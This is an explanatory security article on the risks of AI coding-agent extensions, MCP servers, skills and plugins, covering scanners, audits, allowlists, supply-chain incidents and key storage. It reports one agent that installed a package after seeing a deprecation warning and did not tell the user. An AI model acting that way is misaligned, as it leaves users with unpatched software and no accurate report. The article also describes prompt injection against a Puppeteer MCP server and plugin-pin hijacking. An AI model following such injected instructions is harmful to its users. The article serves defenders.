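Researchers at Glow Labs described coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated but non-malicious MCP server. When a developer asked for a GitHub server, for example, the agent picked an old Anthropic example server instead of the one GitHub maintains. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent apparently took the name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Because Glow examined only sessions involving deprecated servers, the figures don't show how often agents make this mistake.

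Glow found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, which lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection could make it run other programs, even though the developer had approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and wouldn't fix it. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses the flaws.

The deprecated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025 from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. One automated system can download a package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. But the GitHub server alone had 185,239 downloads in a single week, so many people are probably still using it.

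Ordinary security software misses these servers for four reasons. An agent usually starts them with npx, which downloads and runs a package in one step, so they don't appear in the project's list of dependencies. They aren't in the company's software inventory because nobody installed an application. The flaws have no CVEs, so vulnerability scanners don't flag them. Programs that monitor laptops for suspicious behaviour detect only a trusted program fetching a public package.

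Telling the agent to check a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked up the package, got a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

A non-malicious extension can also expose its user's secrets to other extensions. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li analysed the 27,261 VS Code extensions available in September 2023 that contained code and had at least ten installs. They concluded that 2,325 (8.5%) could expose passwords, keys or similar data to any other extension in the same editor. One AI assistant with 331,000 installs kept the user's OpenAI key in the editor's ordinary settings, which every extension can read. The total is a count of possible leaks, not thefts, and comes from an automated classifier that recognised 93% of the credential-related items in a hand-labelled sample. The data is also three years old.

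A thief would still need to get a malicious extension into the same editor. The researchers showed this was possible by uploading test extensions, which passed the marketplace's checks. They removed the extensions straight after approval. The checks may have improved since, but a year later *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,880 VS Code extensions. "Suspicious" here includes a lot of behaviour that isn't theft.

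### How much a scanner can tell

Scanners can look through thousands of extensions in an afternoon, but four studies suggest that owners shouldn't rely on the scan results.

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers risky, so a warning doesn't help an owner choose between two servers. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often gave conflicting results.

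A scanner can also miss most malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test on 120 such servers that the researchers generated, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One popular scanner, mcp-scan, caught four. That is a poor result even for a first version, though the test is more than a year old and generated servers may not resemble real ones.

Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills they all rated (23,702 of 61,990). To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these detection rates may differ for the whole registry.

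In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories for flaws. Only 4.1% of the flaws it reported were exploitable. The search can still be useful, because a person can check a list of suspected flaws faster than read every line of code, but the raw number of alerts is a bad measure of risk.

Suppose that 1% of skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 61% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of harmless skills (the 10% is an invented figure). Out of 1,000 skills, it would flag about six malicious ones and 99 harmless ones, so about one alert in 17 would be real. About four of the 895 skills it passed would be malicious. Choosing only skills that passed would therefore lower the chance of installing a malicious one from 1% to about 0.4%. That makes a free scan worth running, but it doesn't replace looking at the extension.

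### An audit of Ines's laptop

Suppose Ines audits her laptop. She uses VS Code for most of her work, a JetBrains editor for one old project, and her coding agent in both.

She begins by listing what is installed. Her company's software inventory shows the two editors and the agent, but no extensions. She finds two extensions in VS Code, one plugin in the JetBrains editor, two MCP servers in the agent's settings and one skill in a folder. She also checks her project folders for MCP configuration files and hooks, because a colleague may have added a server to a shared project. This step takes the longest and matters most, because she can't judge an extension she doesn't know about.

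Then she identifies each publisher. VS Code's blue tick shows that the publisher owns a web domain and has been in good standing on the marketplace for at least six months. JetBrains' badge shows that the vendor is a real person or company. Neither is a review of the code. Many MCP packages offer even less evidence. According to Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English*, 92% of MCP packages with an identifiable owner had no match to an organisation GitHub had verified. Ines therefore follows the link to the extension from the service's official website, which protects her from lookalike names.

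Next she compares each extension's access with its purpose. She writes down what the extension is for and which files, accounts and commands it needs. Editor extensions get full access whatever their purpose, so she can only decide whether each one is worth the risk. For a remote server, she can reduce the account's permissions. For a skill, she reads the instructions and looks for steps unrelated to its purpose. ClawHub's automated audit does something similar, and flagged one skill because its description and instructions were about different tasks.

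An auditor checks whether an extension is still maintained by looking for an archive notice, a deprecation warning or unanswered security reports. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) summarises a study of Chrome's extension store that found half of the vulnerable extensions were still unpatched two years after disclosure.

Last, she removes the extensions she doesn't need. JetBrains advises restarting the editor after uninstalling a plugin, and warns that changes the plugin made to files or settings may remain. If a removed extension held a key, she also replaces the key.

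| Extension | Purpose | What she finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code formatter | Tidies code every day | Well-known publisher, updated last month | Keep |
| VS Code preview server | Shows web pages while she edits, about twice a year | Honest publisher, but a known flaw and no fix | Uninstall |
| JetBrains commit-message plugin | Describes changes to the old project | Unknown vendor, holds a provider key, and does a job her agent already does | Uninstall and replace the key |
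| Local MCP server for GitHub | Lets the agent read bug reports | Her agent chose a deprecated package | Replace with GitHub's own server |
| Remote MCP server for the company's task tracker | Lets the agent read her tasks | The tracker's maker runs it, but her sign-in covers every project | Keep, with read-only access to one project |
| Slide-formatting skill | Lays out presentations | Tells the agent to install a helper program from an unfamiliar site | Delete |

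Ines now has three extensions instead of six, and one of the three can do less than before. She removed the commit-message plugin because it was unnecessary, though she had no evidence that it was malicious.

### Enforcing the result with an allowlist

Without enforcement, the list of extensions will soon grow again, especially if an agent can install servers on its own. An extension allowlist stops this by letting people install or run only what the company has approved.

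VS Code allows all extensions by default. An administrator can instead permit them by publisher, extension, version or platform, and VS Code then disables any blocked extension that is already installed, according to VS Code's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments*. The administrator should set these rules as a company policy, because a policy overrides the user's own settings. Allowing a whole publisher is easy to maintain, but it also admits anything that publisher releases later. Allowing individual extensions takes more work but is less likely to admit something unexpected. A company can also run a private marketplace that offers only a curated set of extensions (Iyer, 2025, *Introducing the Visual Studio Code Private Marketplace*).

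MCP servers need their own list. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a list of permitted servers and a list of blocked servers, with the blocked list taking priority. Entries should identify servers by something other than their names. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) warns that matching by name is only a convenience, since users can rename servers. If GitHub's software can't read or verify the policy, it blocks the server, which is safer than allowing it. A third setting restricts agent plugins to approved marketplaces, though it was still in preview when GitHub (2026) announced it in June.

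These lists restrict only the tools that check them. In August, GitHub's MCP lists covered its Copilot app, its command-line tool and VS Code. Claude and Codex can't enforce them, so VS Code disables both agents when the controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception that lets them run without the restrictions. JetBrains offers companies a separate product for managing plugins. A firm that uses all of these tools has several lists to maintain and is likely to forget one.

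The choice of marketplace matters too. OX Security submitted a malicious MCP server to several marketplaces as a test, and only GitHub's registry blocked it.

### What an audit can't find

An audit can't find an unknown flaw in a legitimate extension. Ines would have kept an extension written by Microsoft, but Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) describes flaws in two Microsoft extensions that could expose a user's local files.

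The evidence on warning signs strengthens this objection. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared 9,695 MCP servers and found security issues beyond a missing login in 2,259 of them. Popular servers had about as many issues on average as obscure ones, and verified servers about as many as unverified ones. Frequent development made little difference. TrendAI identified the issues through automated analysis with spot checks by hand, so many may be false alarms, and it sells software that inspects MCP traffic. But if the finding is right, Ines can't identify safer code by its publisher or update history.

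Those checks can still be useful in other ways. A publisher's identity helps her avoid an impostor, and an archive notice shows whether anyone will fix the next flaw. The audit also reduces risk even if it doesn't identify the flawed extension, because removing any extension removes its unknown flaws.

Suppose each extension has a 2% chance per year of containing a flaw that somebody exploits on her laptop, and the chances are independent. With six extensions, the chance that at least one is exploited is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. With three, it is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. The 2% is invented, but for any small figure, removing half of the extensions would roughly halve the risk. She gains more if the extensions she removed were riskier than average, as a deprecated server probably is.

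Removing extensions also helps limit leaks between them. If 8.5% of extensions still exposed credentials, a developer with 40 typical ones would have about three or four that did, and a single malicious extension could read all the exposed credentials. A developer with ten would have about one that did.

Reducing each extension's access is harder, and here the answer to the objection is only partly convincing. Ines could limit the task tracker's server to one project, so a flaw in it can no longer expose the others. She couldn't limit the formatter, which has her full rights for as long as she keeps it, and her audit did nothing about any flaw it may have. She could still run the whole editor under a separate user account, which would keep her cloud login away from every extension. For a tool that she uses every day and can't inspect, that is probably a better use of her time than a second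 audit.

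## When to update: malicious releases against unpatched flaws

Ines's audit covered only the extension versions installed that day, and an update can replace any of them overnight. Leaving automatic updates on keeps her exposure windows short, but she may install a hijacked release, a malicious version that an attacker publishes as an update to a legitimate tool. If she turns automatic updates off, she also stops receiving fixes for flaws.

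In 2026 attackers hijacked a model gateway and two editor extensions, and each malicious release was gone within 12 hours. An owner who waited 24 hours before every update would have avoided all three. But attackers began exploiting the Langflow flaw about 20 hours after disclosure, so the same owner would have installed that fix about four hours too late.

### Pins, hashes, signatures and waiting periods

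Version pinning means naming the exact version to install. A developer who pins LiteLLM to 1.82.6 keeps getting that version instead of the newest one. The pin keeps out later malicious releases, but it also keeps out fixes until somebody changes it.

Hash verification checks that a downloaded file is identical to the one recorded earlier. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different hash. The installer calculates the hash of each file it downloads and rejects the file if the hash doesn't match the recorded one. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, recommends a lock file, which records the version and hash of every package a project installs. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so it doesn't give this protection. Hash verification can't detect malicious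 code that was already in the file when its hash was recorded.

Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a project releases new versions through an approved automated process that gets a short-lived token each time, so its maintainers don't need a permanent token that a thief could use months later. Releases can also carry a signed record of which process produced them, and users who check it can spot a release that bypassed the usual process.

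A minimum release age, also known as a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version published less than a set time ago. With a three-day setting, the installer can't use a version published at noon on Monday until noon on Thursday. Until then, it installs the newest version that is old enough. Unlike a pinned tool, a tool with this setting still updates automatically, after the delay.

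### LiteLLM, March 2026

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the registry and removed the files. LiteLLM also warns everyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 that day, which fits the longer figure better.

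The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. They apparently stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials there and uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. In version 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, but installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it, according to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026).

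The two versions had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, so PyPI would have expected about 226,000 to 302,000 in that time. From this, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs had no pinned version and took the newest one. There were fewer victims than downloads because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected, because the image pins its packages. An allowlist of exact addresses for outgoing traffic would have helped everyone else by blocking the domain to which the malware sent data. That domain contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the company, so a person skimming a log might have missed it.

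### Nx Console, May 2026

Nx Console is an editor extension for Nx, a tool for building software. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 18.95.0, on Microsoft's marketplace and on Open VSX, an open-source alternative that Cursor and similar editors use.

The often-repeated figure of 11 minutes counts from when a maintainer received the marketplace's routine email about a new release, six minutes after the upload. NVD's *CVE-2026-48027 Detail* (2026) gives the total as about 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 on Open VSX, though it gives the date as 19 May. According to the company's own account, Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026), Open VSX sends no such email, and the maintainer thought to check it only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace.

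The malicious version may have reached thousands of people in 18 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. One person can account for several activations, so the second number should be larger. Hsu also suggests that Microsoft's count may leave out updates. If so, most victims probably got the malicious version through an automatic update.

The attack began a week earlier, when an Nx contributor installed packages for an unrelated project. One was a hijacked release from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and it was 77 minutes old. Its malware stole the contributor's GitHub login and was using it within 74 seconds.

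The project had a minimum release age of seven days, which should have blocked the package. However, it required an old version of pnpm, the program that installs packages, and versions before 10.16 ignore the setting without warning. Hsu recommends an automatic check that stops the build if pnpm is too old. Anyone who relies on a release age can also test it by trying to install a package published that morning.

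Signed publishing didn't help either, because the attackers had broken into TanStack's approved release process and the malicious packages carried valid signatures. Mozilla.ai, which offers an alternative to LiteLLM, claims in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that Trusted Publishers "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is plausible for LiteLLM, where the attackers published with stolen credentials, but it doesn't hold when attackers take over the release process, as they did at TanStack.

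A lock file from the day before would also have kept the new version out, so Hsu goes a little too far in concluding that TanStack's users had no defence except delay. Nx's own gap was that any core contributor could publish Nx Console without anyone else's approval. A second person must now approve each release.

### Cursor's marketplace, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users received them, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Anthropic's own extension was not compromised.

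According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), Fireworks AI, which ran models for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The key could only read stored records of coding sessions, but some of those records contained other credentials. The attacker used them to get into Cursor's internal tools, and eventually used another stolen credential to put the altered copies in the cache from which the marketplace delivers extensions.

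The extension added the attacker's SSH key to the machine and opened a tunnel to the attacker's server. The attacker could log in only if the machine was accepting SSH connections, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn these on. The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets. Uninstalling it doesn't remove the key or the tunnel, so Cursor's advice is to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace every credential they could reach, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

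*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the altered copies had Anthropic's real extension ID. An allowlist of approved publishers would therefore have let them through. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," said Ax Sharma of Manifold Security. Comparing the file's hash with the hash of Anthropic's own copy would have revealed the change, but a hash taken from Cursor's marketplace that morning would have matched the malicious file.

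A minimum release age might also have failed here. If the attacker altered a copy of a version that was already several days old, an installer that checks the version's official publication date would have accepted the altered copy. An owner who updated extensions once a week, on any day but that Thursday, would have been safe.

### Plugin4Shell and pins that tools don't check

A pin protects a user only if the tool confirms that it has loaded the pinned code. The four coding agents in AIR's disclosure of 17 September 2026 didn't check this.

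Agent plugins usually come from git repositories. Each saved state of a repository, called a commit, has a hash calculated from its contents. A marketplace can review a plugin and record the hash of the commit it reviewed. When someone installs the plugin, the agent downloads the repository and asks git to switch to that commit. Because the hash depends on the contents, this should be as strong as hash verification.

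According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents asked for the right commit but never checked which one they got. A git branch is a named label that the repository's owner can move from one commit to another. In Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, git could mistake a branch for the commit if the branch's name looked like the commit's hash. The repository's owner, or someone who had taken it over, could then choose what code ran while the pin still appeared intact. Gemini CLI had a related defect in how it fetched commits. All four agents needed to compare the loaded commit with the pin and stop if they differed.

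Automatic updates made this worse. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and repeat the faulty step each time, so the malicious code could replace a plugin that was already installed. But the fix came as an update to the agent, so developers who had held back agent updates for safety still had the flaw.

According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Restricting Copilot to plugins hosted on GitHub should therefore block this attack until a fix arrives, but this doesn't help users of the retired Gemini CLI.

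### Waiting 0, 24 or 72 hours

The table below compares three delays. For the malicious releases, it assumes a machine that checks for updates once a day at a random time. For the flaw, it assumes that the fix comes out with the disclosure and that the owner installs it as soon as the delay allows.

| Case | No delay | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, available for 2 h 32 min | 11% chance of installing it | Avoided | Avoided |
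| Nx Console on Microsoft's marketplace, 18 min | 1% chance | Avoided | Avoided |
| Nx Console on Open VSX, 36 min | 3% chance | Avoided | Avoided |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, 11 h 8 min | 46% chance | Avoided, if the age counts from the alteration | Avoided, on the same condition |
| Flaw exploited 20 hours after disclosure | Fixed in time | Exposed to attack for 4 hours | Exposed to attack for 52 hours |

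Each percentage is the time the release was available divided by 24 hours. More frequent checks raise the percentages, and a machine that checked every hour would certainly have installed the malicious LiteLLM and Claude Code releases.

A 12-hour delay would have done better than any of these, because it would have avoided every malicious release and installed the fix eight hours before the first attack. But this result depends on a handful of cases, and if the Cursor incident had lasted an hour longer, the delay would not have avoided it.

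The right delay depends mostly on whether strangers can connect to the tool. On the invented server from earlier, a compromise does $50,000 of damage, and one attack succeeds every two days, starting 20 hours after disclosure. A 24-hour delay gives attackers four hours. By the same formula, that adds 1 − e^(−0.5 × 4/24), or about 8%, to the chance of a compromise, for an expected loss of about $4,000 per urgent flaw. A 72-hour delay raises the expected loss to about $33,000.

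Suppose the tool has four urgent flaws a year and a 5% chance per year of a malicious release that stays available as long as Cursor's did. Avoiding such a release saves an average of 0.05 × 0.46 × $50,000, or about $1,150 a year.

| Delay | Saved by avoiding malicious releases | Cost of late fixes, port open to the internet | Cost of late fixes, port closed to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $1,150 | $16,000 | $170 |
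| 72 hours | $1,150 | $132,000 | $2,200 |

Based on these figures, delaying updates by 24 hours is a bad idea for a server open to the internet but a good one for the same server behind a firewall. Ines's coding agent is like the firewalled server because it accepts no connections from strangers, so she should wait a day. The support team should close the port before setting a delay.

The model understates the benefit of the 72-hour delay because it assumes somebody finds every malicious release within 12 hours. If some take two days to find, the longer delay avoids more of them. PyPI uses three days as its example, and that delay could be reasonable for a tool with few urgent flaws.

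Either delay is short compared with how long many organisations take to patch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service management providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). An extra day would make little difference to a company that slow, which should first reduce its existing delay.

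### Letting urgent fixes through

One remedy is to exempt security fixes from the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, which automatically propose package updates to developers, do this by default. For the flaw in the table, the exemption removes the four hours of exposure, and the delay still blocks the three malicious releases because none of them was a fix for a published flaw.

The exemption works only if an independent source identifies the release as a fix, because an attacker who controls a package can write "urgent security update" in its release notes. The owner should rely on an advisory that names the fixed version, and exempt only that version. PyPI gives a single command that turns off the delay for one exact version. The project's other packages must also be pinned, or the same command may fetch brand-new versions of them.

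Silent fixes, such as OpenCode's in September, are not exempt from the waiting period because nothing marks them as urgent. For OpenCode, a one-day wait mattered little because nobody had published the flaw yet.

Another remedy is to keep the delay but cut off access to the tool until the delay ends. If the support team blocks all outside connections when an advisory appears, a stranger can't exploit the flaw during the 24-hour wait, but customers get no answers for a day. If the outage costs $300 an hour, the total is $7,200, more than the $4,000 expected loss from waiting with the port open. The exemption is cheaper for this server. Cutting off access makes more sense for a demonstration server or an internal tool that can sit idle for a day, or when no fix exists yet.

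The team could instead install the fix immediately and restrict the tool's outgoing connections for the first few days. If the release is malicious, it then can't easily send anything out. A strict allowlist would have blocked LiteLLM's malware and the tunnel from the altered Claude Code extension. It would have worked less well against Nx Console's malware, which could also send stolen data through DNS lookups and through GitHub, a site many developers' allowlists include.

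Blocking a malicious release's connections doesn't remove it either. The Claude Code extension retried its tunnel about every 60 seconds, so it would have connected soon after somebody lifted the restriction. The team should lift the restriction only after checking that the version is still available and that nobody has reported a problem with it.

### Relying on others to install first

Delaying updates protects people partly because others install them right away. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the malware in LiteLLM was discovered because a bug in it crashed somebody's machine. If everyone had waited three days to install that release, no crash would have exposed the malware during that time.

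According to PyPI, the first report about LiteLLM came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. For a rough estimate of how waiting affects detection, suppose that reports depend only on how many people install a release. If half of the installers had waited, the first report would have taken about 2 hours 38 minutes. If 99% had waited, it would have taken about five and a half days, longer than the delay itself.

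That assumption is too pessimistic, because some detection doesn't depend on users. Security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI, and reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine. In Nx's case, the maintainer would have received the marketplace's email even if nobody had installed the extension. There are also plenty of early installers for now, since 40–50% of LiteLLM installs still take the newest version. Delays will depend less on early installers if more registries scan releases before making them available and notify maintainers of every upload, which Open VSX did not do.

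### Extensions that turn malicious later

Delays also fail when an attacker writes code that stays harmless for longer than the minimum release age, because that setting measures only how old a release is.

Suppose the designer from earlier installs an image-preview extension containing code that will start copying saved logins in August. The extension comes out in June, passes a 72-hour delay, and works perfectly for two months. Pinning keeps the same version in place, hash verification confirms that nobody has altered it, and the signature correctly identifies its publisher, but the theft still begins in August. An extension that downloads its instructions from a website while it runs can change even more easily, since it needs no new release.

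AIR built a malicious skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents, according to Help Net Security. In separate research, it found 925 skills in use that could have been turned against their users because someone other than the original maintainers had taken over the repositories. Those skills had reached 134,000 agents. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins, so it benefits from alarm about them, but the JetBrains plugins that stole provider keys support the concern. The earliest of those plugins had been available for months, so no practical delay before installing would have kept it out.

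When malicious code arrives in an update, delaying installation can still help if someone notices the code in time. If the code was there from the start, the owner has to rely on limits that don't depend on the release's age, such as an outgoing-traffic allowlist around the whole editor or fewer extensions. An attacker who leaves code dormant in a public package also risks discovery, because researchers have months to find it.

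## Keeping provider keys out of files and out of the tool

The malware in LiteLLM's hijacked releases and the intruders on Langflow servers both looked for keys and passwords the tools could access. Owners can't always keep malicious code out, but they can reduce what it finds. Provider keys are hard to hide because an AI tool needs one, or an equivalent login, for every call to a model.

Machines often hold many copies of the same secret. In late 2025, hijacked npm packages copied secrets from thousands of machines in an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 294,842 copies of 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 machines. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, found that at least 3,760 of the distinct secrets still worked when it checked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as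 settings files, build output and tool caches, so an owner who deletes the one copy they remember may leave seven others. Automated build servers made up 59% of the machines, so the figures describe company infrastructure as much as laptops.

### One key in five places

Suppose Ines is writing a small program that summarises bug reports, and her company gives her a provider key for it.

Anyone who can open a repository can read a key pasted into its source code, and because git keeps earlier versions, they can still read it after someone deletes the line. Keeping the repository private helps less than it seems to, because a company's internal code may be open to every employee and contractor. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Coding agents make this mistake too. Over 2025, 3.2% of the public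 commits that Claude Code helped write leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, although the gap had closed by December.

Ines then moves the key to a configuration file and tells git to ignore the file. Colleagues no longer receive the key with the code, but any program running under her account can read the file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists other ways the key can leak. A flaw in unrelated software may let an attacker read the file, a backup program may copy it to cloud storage, and other users of a shared computer can read it if its permissions are loose.

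Next Ines tries an environment variable. Docker's *Credentials* warns that these variables are plain text and visible to other processes running as the same user. A program also normally passes its variables to whatever it starts, so if her coding agent has the key in its environment, every test, installer and script it runs has the key too. Many developers set the variable in a file that runs whenever they open a terminal, which puts the key back in a plain file.

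A secret store, such as the keychain built into a laptop, keeps the key encrypted and releases it according to access rules. A credential proxy is a separate process that holds the key and adds it to requests after they leave the tool.

| Where the key is | Someone with the repository | Another program on the machine | An attacker running code inside the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, including from old versions | Yes, if a copy of the code is there | Yes |
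| Configuration file | Only if somebody commits the file | Yes | Yes |
| Environment variable | No, unless a committed file sets it | Usually | Yes |
| Secret store | No | Depends on how strictly the store identifies programs | Yes, once the tool has fetched the key |
| Credential proxy | No | Depends on where the proxy keeps the key | No, but the attacker can make calls with it |

The third column assumes that the other program runs under the same user account as the tool. Malware with administrator rights can get the key in every row, because it can also read the memory of the store or the proxy.

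### Keys in public MCP files

GitGuardian searched public GitHub for configuration files used with MCP servers and found 24,008 distinct secrets exposed in 2025. When tested, 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. That is a minimum, because the rest may include live keys for services that GitGuardian can't test, as well as cancelled keys and example values. These totals don't show what share of MCP users leaked a key, and they leave out files on laptops and in private repositories.

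Most of the working secrets were for services other than OpenAI and Anthropic. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists Google keys first, at 19.2%, then PostgreSQL database logins, at 14%, and keys for three web-search and page-reading services, at 11% to 12% each. The database logins are probably the most dangerous, since a thief can use one to copy customer records, while a stolen search key mostly costs its owner money.

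Many of these developers were following instructions. According to GitGuardian, the setup guides of popular MCP servers put the key in the command that starts the server or in the settings file that people commit. A safer file contains only the name of a secret, and the AI application looks up the secret in a store when it starts the server. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* similarly recommends that the application use a token obtained by logging in and kept in a vault, instead of a fixed key written into the server's settings.

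Keys can also end up in a file by accident. When a user approved a command in Claude Code and chose "don't ask again", the agent could save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub. About 1% of them (1,122) held at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 secrets. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program tells git to ignore the file, so somebody must have added the exposed copies by hand.

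Scanning before a commit would have caught many of these leaks. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, each flagged between 50% and 57% of the files with secrets, but both missed 215 files (19%). If the developers' commands had fetched the password from a store, the files would not have contained it.

### How a secret store works

Laptops have a built-in secret store, such as the keychain on macOS. Companies usually use a larger one, such as HashiCorp Vault or their cloud provider's service. Suppose the support team moves its provider keys out of environment variables and into its cloud provider's store.

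1. **Encryption.** An administrator saves the key. The store encrypts it with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that it keeps in a separate, more heavily protected system. Somebody who steals a disk or a backup gets only unreadable data.
2. **Access policy.** The administrator writes a rule, for example that only the support server may read this key, and that it may not change it.
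3. **Identification.** When the agent framework starts, it asks the store for the key. The cloud platform supplies a signed statement of which server is asking, and the store checks the signature.
4. **Release.** If the rule allows that server to read the key, the store decrypts it and sends it over an encrypted connection.
5. **Audit log.** The store records which identity asked for which secret, when, and whether it received it.

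Without the signed statement, the framework would need a password to open the store, and the team would have to keep that password in a file. This common mistake adds a step for the attacker but leaves a plain-text secret on the server that is as useful to them as the original.

The audit log helps after a theft, because the team can see which secrets the server fetched and replace only those. It doesn't record what the framework did with a key after receiving it.

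Credential stores on laptops identify programs less strictly. Docker's *Manage credentials* recommends the operating system's keychain because it controls access for each application. On Linux machines without one, Docker's software stores credentials in a file, and any process that can read the file can get them. Once the user unlocks a Linux keyring, most programs in the same session can usually read its contents. Moving a key from a settings file to a keyring still protects it from exposure through backups and accidental commits, but may not protect it from malware running as the user.

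### Why storing a key differs from using it

A secret store controls who receives a key but doesn't protect the key after delivering it. Once the framework fetches a key, an attacker running code there can read it from memory. The attacker can also request the key from the store again, because the request comes from a server that the policy allows. If the Langflow servers attacked in March had used a store, printing the environment variables might have revealed nothing, but a patient intruder could still have got the keys.

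An attacker can sometimes steal a provider key without running code in the tool. The Claude Code flaw CVE-2026-21852, for example, let a hostile project redirect requests that carried the key. Even if Ines had kept the key in the best store available, Claude Code would have fetched it and sent it to the attacker.

To protect a key from an attacker inside the tool, the owner has to either keep the key out of the tool with a credential proxy or give the tool only a short-lived token.

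### How a credential proxy works

Docker Sandboxes keeps its credential proxy outside the agent's virtual machine, on the developer's own computer. A workshop by the developer community Collabnix follows a call from Google's Gemini agent. With the approval that Docker describes in its documentation, the steps are:

1. Ines saves the provider key in her laptop's keychain.
2. She approves its use by a particular kit, which is a packaged configuration for an agent. Docker treats this as separate from saving the key, and records which domains she has approved.
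3. The agent sends a request to the model provider without a key.
4. The proxy intercepts the request and checks where it is going.
5. If the destination is approved, the proxy reads the key from the keychain, adds it to the request and sends the request on.
6. The provider's reply goes back to the agent through the proxy.

To do this, the proxy must read the request, which the agent would normally encrypt all the way to the provider. It therefore decrypts the agent's traffic and re-encrypts it for the provider, so a compromised proxy exposes every prompt and reply as well as the keys.

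A developer writing on DZone tested the arrangement from inside a sandbox. The developer searched the agent's environment variables for keys and passwords and found none, yet the agent made authenticated calls throughout the session. One person's tests can't rule out a flaw, and another researcher later found one in the same product.

Other companies sell or publish similar proxies. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* adds keys to requests outside the sandbox and limits which destinations the sandbox can contact. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, a router removes any credentials the sandbox supplies and adds the real ones. OpenShell can also deliver credentials into the sandbox when it starts. NVIDIA says neither method lets the agent see the real key, but a team that relies on the second should check by searching the sandbox's environment, as the DZone author did.

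A proxy that overwrites whatever key the agent sends, instead of only adding a missing one, also helps if a hijacked agent tries to upload files to an approved provider with the attacker's key. The files go to the owner's account, and the attacker can't collect them without separate access to that account.

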